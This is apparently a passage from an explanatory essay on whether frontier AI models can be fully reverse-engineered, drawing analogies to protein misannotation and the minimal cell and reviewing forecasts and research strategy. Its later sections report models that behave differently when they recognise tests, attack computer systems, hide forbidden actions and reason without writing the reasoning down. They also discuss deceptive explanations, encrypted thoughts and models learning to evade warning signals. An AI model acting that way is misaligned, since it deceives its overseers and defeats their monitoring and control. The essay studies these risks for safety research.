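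Swiss-Prot's error rate was close to zero for most families. In the three databases that relied mainly on software, average rates ranged from about 5 to 63 per cent, depending on the group of enzymes. In one of these databases, the share of entries that were wrong rose from almost none of those submitted in 1993 to about 40 per cent of those submitted in 2005.

Some errors had apparently spread by copying. One protein carried the name of an enzyme called mandelate racemase, although its sequence fitted a different enzyme much better. Schnoes and colleagues found 11 very similar proteins with the same wrong name. If each act of copying preserves a correct label with probability q, and nobody checks along the way, then

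chance that the label is right after n copies = qⁿ

If q is 95 per cent, a label copied five times in a row has a 77 per cent chance of still being correct. A rule based directly on tested proteins avoids this accumulation of errors because every label is only one step from an experiment.

Correcting a wrong label doesn't correct the copies made from it, and often nobody corrects the original. When Schnoes and colleagues went back to 111 entries they had found to be wrong, only three had a corrected label. One reason was that the database served as an archive, so the labels belonged to whoever had submitted them.

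Of the wrong labels, 85 per cent were more specific than the evidence allowed. The software could often identify the broad group an enzyme belonged to, but it also assigned an exact reaction. Schnoes and colleagues recommended giving only the broad group in such cases and attaching a code to each label to show what kind of evidence supports it. The drawback is that many proteins would have only vague labels.

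These enzymes were harder than average to annotate, because each group contains similar proteins that carry out different reactions. Schnoes and colleagues warned against applying their error rates to whole databases. But *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation*, a 2021 laboratory study, still found errors. It tested 122 proteins from a single class of enzymes and found four other kinds of activity among them. From the protein sequences, the researchers inferred that at least 78 per cent of the class might have the wrong label. That class is little studied, and neither study gives an error rate for UniProt's 202 million automatic entries today.

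### The cell with 149 unexplained genes

Studying a simple enough organism might close the remaining gaps. In 2016, Hutchison and colleagues at the J. Craig Venter Institute announced a bacterium with 473 genes and the smallest genome of any cell that can grow on its own in laboratory broth.

Researchers started with a synthetic copy of a natural bacterium's genome, which had 901 genes. They disrupted genes by inserting pieces of DNA into them, which is a form of ablation, and noted which disruptions killed the cell or slowed its growth. Then they designed a genome containing little beyond the genes the cell needed, assembled it from short pieces of DNA and put it into another bacterium. The resulting cell divided about every three hours.

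The researchers had chosen every gene in the cell and could remove any of them to see what happened, but they could not give a specific function for 149 of the 473 genes (31.5 per cent). They knew from the design process only that the cell needed these 149. For 79 of them, according to *Essential metabolism for a minimal cell* (2019), they could not even name a broad category.

Researchers have since explained some of the 149 genes. In *Unknown unknowns*, Danchin and Fang (2016) asked, as an engineer would, what jobs the cell must need done and which genes might do them. Later work suggested that some of the genes clear away damaged molecules, a job people had initially overlooked. *Data Incompleteness May form a Hard-to-Overcome Barrier to Decoding Life's Mechanism* (2022) reports that one computational analysis assigned presumed functions to 66 of the 149.

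In *Minimal organism JCVI-syn3.0, an engineered derivative of Mycoplasma mycoides*, Mushegian, Yamamoto and colleagues (2026) examined 56 proteins that the 2016 analyses had left unexplained. They compared the proteins' sequences and predicted shapes with those of known proteins and found informative matches for 16, leaving 40 with no prediction. They estimate that about 15 per cent of the cell's genes have an unknown function. Their 16 predictions still need laboratory testing.

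Some of those predictions also raise new questions. Five of the proteins resemble known enzymes but lack amino acids that the enzymes need to work, so they must have a different function or none. One protein appears to carry molecules across the cell's membrane, but it isn't clear whether it carries a sugar or a building block of DNA. Another program had predicted that it carries a vitamin.

A few of the genes may seem necessary only because disrupting them interferes with neighbouring genes. Mushegian and colleagues suggest this might be why a cell with no parasites to fight seems to need proteins related to bacterial immune systems, though it can't explain all of them. Ablating part of a neural network can be similarly misleading if it disturbs other parts of the computation.

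Software can copy a label to a protein only from a similar one, and it has little to compare the unexplained proteins with, even though they aren't especially unusual. About 61 per cent of them have no section that matches a known protein family, compared with 11 per cent of all the cell's proteins.

### Predicting effects without explaining them

Predicting a protein's shape has advanced faster than explaining what the protein does. AlphaFold, a program that predicts shape from sequence, made a confident prediction for half of one of the 40 remaining proteins. That half looks like a cupped palm, but Mushegian and colleagues found no close match in the databases they searched, and the protein's function is still unknown.

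AlphaGenome, a neural network from Google DeepMind, makes predictions about DNA itself. Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome*, designed it mainly to predict what happens when a mutation falls outside the parts of genes that encode proteins. More than 98 per cent of observed human genetic variation lies there. The model reads a million letters of DNA and predicts 5,930 kinds of measurement in human cells, such as how active each gene is in a particular tissue. To estimate what a mutation does, researchers run the model twice:

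predicted effect = prediction for the altered DNA − prediction for the original DNA

AlphaGenome predicts the effects of a mutation in less than a second. It matched or beat the best other models on 25 of 26 tests of such predictions, but its predictions are far from perfect. When it ranked mutations by how much they change a gene's activity, the correlation with measured effects was 0.49, up from 0.39 for an earlier model.

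Avsec and colleagues also used AlphaGenome to investigate how a mutation works. In some leukaemia patients, a small insertion of DNA makes a cancer gene called TAL1 more active. The model predicted this increase. The researchers then altered the DNA letters around the insertion one at a time and recorded how the prediction changed. The results pointed to a short sequence created by the insertion, where a protein called MYB can attach, as laboratory researchers had found years earlier. They also pointed to a second short sequence nearby, whose role is unknown.

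The model therefore helps people find explanations, as Avsec and colleagues argue it should, but it outputs only numbers. The researchers could explain the first sequence because earlier work had identified it, but for the second they had only the prediction that it matters. AlphaGenome is also a neural network with transformer layers, so understanding how it reaches its predictions would require reverse-engineering it too.

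A tool as successful as AlphaGenome would add less to the study of a language model. Biologists need AlphaGenome because experiments on cells are slow, but experiments on a language model are already quick.

### How far the same approach could stretch for Kimi K3

Software has annotated about as many proteins in UniProt as Kimi K3 has neurons, 254 million. For every 350 or so proteins that software has annotated, people have carefully annotated one. At the same ratio, people would have to explain about 718,000 neurons carefully. That would take 360 person-years at an hour each, or 36,000 at 100 hours each, which is about the pace of the curve-detector study. Even the larger figure is less than a third of the 127,000 person-years needed to spend an hour on every neuron.

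Whether such a core would be enough depends on how reliably similar neurons do similar jobs. Biologists have reason to expect related proteins to share functions because they have common ancestors, but neurons have no such ancestry. Some neurons come in families, but the enzyme databases suggest that automatic labels would be least reliable where members of a family look alike but do different things. Evidence codes would help here too, by showing whether someone tested a label by changing the neuron or a program copied it from a similar neuron.

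The minimal cell suggests that some neurons would remain unexplained even with quick experiments. After ten years of work by several groups, Mushegian and colleagues still had no predicted function for 40 of the cell's 438 proteins, or 9 per cent. The same share of Kimi K3's neurons would be about 23 million.

Biologists also have much more time, because genomes change so slowly that a catalogue of genes stays useful for decades. Mushegian and colleagues, for example, worked in 2026 from a list of unexplained genes made in 2016. Some of those genes have relatives in other species, including humans, so explaining one may help explain others. Labels on a frontier model's neurons, by contrast, often don't carry over to the model that replaces it.

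## Could it be done in time to matter?

Developers would benefit most from a full explanation of a model before they release it, or before they depend on AI that people can no longer control. Whether the work could be done in time therefore depends on when a complete or nearly complete explanation of a frontier model might exist, and when AI might become too powerful for developers to wait for one.

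### Target dates for interpretability

The best-known target dates come from *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The essay gives the company's goal as interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei also bet strongly that within five to ten years (2030 to 2035) the field would have an "MRI for AI", a scan with a high chance of revealing whether a model tends to lie or seek power, and whether users could trick it into ignoring its safeguards.

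Neither target is complete reverse engineering, because a scan could find most problems and still leave most parts of the model unexplained. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. He expected researchers to find millions of circuits in a model, but they had so far found only a small number, by hand.

Another forecast from 2025 rests on a calculation. It accompanied the proposal, described earlier, to reward interpretability methods for helping with tasks that a program can check. Its author asked when AI could do open-ended interpretability research, including inventing new kinds of method, and assumed that this would require AI that can handle projects that take a person between 40 and 1,000 hours. If AI can now handle projects of h hours, needs to handle projects of H hours, and doubles its range every d days, the wait is

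t = d × log₂(H / h)

The author took d to be 100 to 250 days, based on work by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR measures how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 it put the best model at about one hour. As of December 2026, the strongest agents often finish software tasks that would take a person a day or more. The table therefore shows results for two current values of h, a working day and a working week.

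| Starting point | AI can handle 40-hour projects | AI can handle 1,000-hour projects |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, h = 1 hour | September 2026 to November 2028 | December 2027 to January 2032 |
| December 2026, h = 8 hours | July 2027 to July 2028 | November 2028 to September 2031 |
| December 2026, h = 40 hours | already | March 2028 to February 2030 |

The original forecast gave a 66 per cent chance of automation between 2027 and 2030. Progress since then has been within the range of doubling times it assumed. An increase from one hour to eight in under 21 months is a doubling about every 209 days, and an increase from one hour to 40 over the same period is a doubling about every 118 days.

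The biggest uncertainty is H. Raising it from 40 hours to 1,000 adds 4.6 doublings, which would take between 15 months and more than three years. H could be lower if several people could have worked on parts of a project at the same time, because only the longest unbroken stretch would count. But software tasks usually come with tests that show whether the model succeeded, and interpretability projects may not. An agent that fails at half of its interpretability projects is much less useful if nobody can tell which half. The forecast dates therefore depend on finding a way for a program to score the research reliably.

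Even if automation arrives on time, it may not lead to a complete explanation. The author gave these chances for where progress would stall for a year after the first success:

- 5 per cent for full decompilation, which is roughly level 3.
- 35 per cent for an account that reproduces much of the model's performance, but only about as much as a model trained with a tenth of the compute would have. The dictionary for GPT-4 already caused a loss of that size in a single layer, so achieving this for a whole network would still be a big advance.
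- 25 per cent for a collection of specialised tools that answer particular questions but give people no systematic insight.
- 15 per cent for methods that beat interpretability by only observing what the model does.
- 20 per cent for something else.

The 5 per cent is one person's guess, and it doesn't rule out reaching full decompilation later.

Agents able to do the research could get through a whole model quickly. If each of Kimi K3's 254 million neurons took an agent an hour, 100,000 agents would finish in about 106 days. At the $4 an hour that Anthropic paid for its research agents, that would cost about $1 billion. But checking every result once would still take 6,300 person-years of human work, and *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a review of AI safety research, estimates that only 100 to 200 people work full-time on that approach. It would take 200 people more than 31 years. A complete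 account by the 2030s would therefore require the field to grow enormously, or people to check only a sample and rely on machines to check the rest.

### When might it be too late?

Amodei thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and he considered it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work. On these estimates, such AI could arrive three to nine years before the full scan. He thought every advance in interpretability would improve the odds, so he did not see this as all or nothing.

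Forecasts made in late 2026 vary widely. Forbes Australia reported that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said in November that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In a debate Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

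If Christiano is right, even the earliest date for Amodei's scan may be too late, and a complete account would almost certainly come too late. If Erdil's median is right, the field has about 14 years, enough for the scan even if it takes until 2035. But 200 people working for 14 years would supply only 2,800 person-years, less than half the labor needed to check an explanation of every neuron in Kimi K3 once. By then, developers would have replaced Kimi K3 many times.

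Developers could gain time by slowing down. In 2025 Amodei argued that controls on chip exports to China could give democracies a lead of one or two years in AI. They could then use part of that lead to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. He thought competition would make any slowdown essentially impossible without such a lead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed legislation that would require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated in December that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

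Delays of this length would do little for complete reverse engineering by hand. Even 300 people working through a two-year pause would add only 600 person-years, less than a tenth of the checking Kimi K3 would need. Agents could do far more in that time, but they wouldn't get better at the research if the pause stopped AI from improving. The most useful pause for interpretability would halt the training of stronger models but let researchers use the strongest existing ones as much as they liked.

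### Why two leading teams changed course

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had moved from complete reverse engineering to practical safety problems. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains the decision.

They were disappointed with the results of ambitious work, including their own. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and the error in rebuilding a model's activity did not seem to be going away. Larger dictionaries kept revealing concepts that smaller ones had left in the error. Self-repair still made ablations hard to interpret, and models designed to be interpretable showed no sign of becoming cheap enough at frontier scale. Meanwhile, the behaviour people most wanted to understand had become more complicated. A current model may write a long chain of reasoning, call outside tools and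 respond to the results, but most methods were designed to explain the choice of a single next word.

Nanda and colleagues wanted their research to be useful within about ten years. They especially valued work that could help within two to five years, because they thought AI might match people across most tasks by then. They now try to find out within two weeks whether a new line of research is working, and drop it if they see no sign that it is.

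They also argued that partial understanding is often enough. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model's measured rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to zero because it had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction in the model's activity related to this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They had calculated the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better, despite the field's years of work on them.

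Nanda and colleagues consider it real progress that agents can now carry out some investigations, and they recommend research on teaching agents to do more. But more labour alone would not overcome most of the obstacles they describe. For example, running more agents would not remove the error in a dictionary or stop a model from compensating for an ablation. Agents would help most if they could invent better methods, and the 2025 forecast was an attempt to estimate when that would happen.

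The team answered "Maybe?" to whether it was "just giving up", and conceded that, strictly speaking, it was giving up on complete reverse engineering. It still called the ambitious approach one bet among several and couldn't rule out success with more time and investment. Nanda and colleagues want such work judged by whether it helps with real tasks, rather than by how closely a dictionary reproduces a model's activity.

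One commenter objected that this way of choosing projects discourages the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for, or limited themselves to plans that would be useful within ten years. Nanda and colleagues accept that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and say their own team disagrees about how much of it to do. They think many researchers enjoy it most, so the field already does too much of it.

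Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later, but Lindsey attributes it more to urgent new work than to disappointment. Claude and other models had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators wanted to know what the models were "thinking" when they did this, and interpretability is well suited to finding out.

Monitoring had also become harder. Developers often look for problems by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which works only if the model writes down the reasoning that matters. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing that reasoning down. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's team therefore wants to start using tools that read a model's internal activity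 soon.

Work on finding hidden misbehaviour should help Anthropic meet Amodei's target of detecting most model problems by 2027, and may bring his other target, the full scan, closer. But these changes have left fewer people working on complete reverse engineering at two of the companies with the best access to frontier models.

### The case for still aiming at full understanding

Four days after Google DeepMind's announcement, Leo Gao, who led the work on weight-sparse transformers at OpenAI, defended the ambitious goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao argues that people who know why a safety method works can better predict when it will stop working. Without that knowledge, they are like someone who fixes a program by changing settings at random until the problem goes away. Gao also wants knowledge that will still apply to future AI, which may be very different from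 current models.

Gao disagrees that ambitious work lacks good measures of progress, and suggests one much like the test for level 2. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures Gao can think of, so the field has to use weaker measures. He sees this as a reason to carry on, because researchers have plenty of room to improve and can tell when they do. But a more rigorous result often looks no more impressive than an older, weaker one, so people have little incentive to produce it.

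Gao points to how much simpler circuits have become since the Mary and John study, which found a circuit of 26 attention heads with 64 channels each. In the sparse models, about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity. Gao acknowledges that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because his team trained new models to be interpretable instead of explaining existing ones.

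Gao suggests that the next milestone should be an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, which would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2. GPT-1 has about 117 million parameters, and Kimi K3 has about 24,000 times as many. If researchers finished GPT-1 today and then doubled the size of model they could fully explain every year, they would need more than 14 years to reach Kimi K3. Gao doesn't expect sparse training itself to work at frontier scale. He hopes that small models will reveal recurring patterns that make larger ones quicker to explain, but he acknowledges that full understanding may be impossible.

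A commenter on Gao's post thinks it is, because no person can hold all the detail in a model. If people look up only the details needed for one question, a single part they overlooked could invalidate the answer, which is the problem Olah described. The commenter wrote that if people settle for a well-supported answer without certainty, it is unclear how their aim differs from the pragmatic one.

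Another commenter defended the ambitious work as a long-term investment. Practical methods usually find a warning signal that developers can act on, but training a model to avoid triggering the signal may teach it to hide the problem. A deeper understanding could let developers correct the cause. The commenter thought it plausible that ambitious work would succeed in time, because powerful AI may be more than a few years away and AI may be able to do much of the research. They would call a research programme promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort and perhaps a great deal of AI labour, whereas Google DeepMind's team wants signs of success much sooner.

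Cammarata is counting on AI labour too. If people can read neurons directly, as he argues, they can have agents test large numbers of explanations of the original network without first spending years designing better dictionaries. He writes that the outlook may be "far better than I'd feared". In *on optimism for interpretability*, his employer, Goodfire, also expects the necessary tools to be ready before superintelligent models are in wide use. Goodfire is expressing confidence in tools its business depends on, and its prediction covers designing understandable AI systems as well as explaining existing ones.

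The Information reported in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. OpenAI has far more money than Goodfire. That money could pay for agents and compute immediately, but training people to check the results would take longer.

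### Leaving the job to stronger AI

If future AI could do most of the work, researchers might do better to wait for it. The price of the machine part of the job falls an estimated 13-fold every year, so at that rate, work that would cost $1 billion today would cost about $6 million in two years. Most labels made now would also be useless for the models people will worry about then.

But some work is worth doing early. Interpretability lacks a collection of reliable examples like the one that helped automate brain mapping, and waiting won't produce one. A collection made now would still help test future agents, even if every model in it were obsolete. Better ways of scoring explanations would also remain useful.

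The main objection to waiting is that people would have to trust the AI that does the work. They want to inspect a very capable model because its behaviour alone may not reveal whether it is safe, and they would have the same doubt about an equally capable model that explained it to them. A deceptive model could leave the few parts that matter out of an otherwise accurate account, and a random check of the parts would be unlikely to include them. One commenter on Gao's post raised the worse possibility that an AI might encrypt its own thoughts, leaving investigators with nothing they could read.

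People could reduce the risk but not remove it. They could have an older, weaker model check the work, or compare explanations from several companies' models, although models with similar training may make the same mistakes. They could also accept only explanations that pass experiments on the original network. An experiment can catch a false statement about a neuron regardless of who wrote it, but is much less likely to reveal that an agent left something out.

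The author of the 2025 forecast therefore attached particular importance to whether AI can do interpretability research while simpler safeguards, such as monitoring what a model does, are still enough to control it. If so, there will be a period when AI is capable enough to do the work and people can still safely use it. Suppose that AI becomes able to do the research when it can handle projects of H₁ hours, and that the safeguards stop being enough when it can handle projects of H₂ hours. The period then lasts

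d × log₂(H₂ / H₁)

Nobody knows the value of H₁ or H₂. If H₂ were four times H₁, the period would last two doublings, or between 200 and 500 days. That would be long enough for 100,000 agents to spend an hour on every neuron in Kimi K3. In 500 days, 300 people spending three minutes on each explanation could check about 16 million, or 6 per cent of the total.
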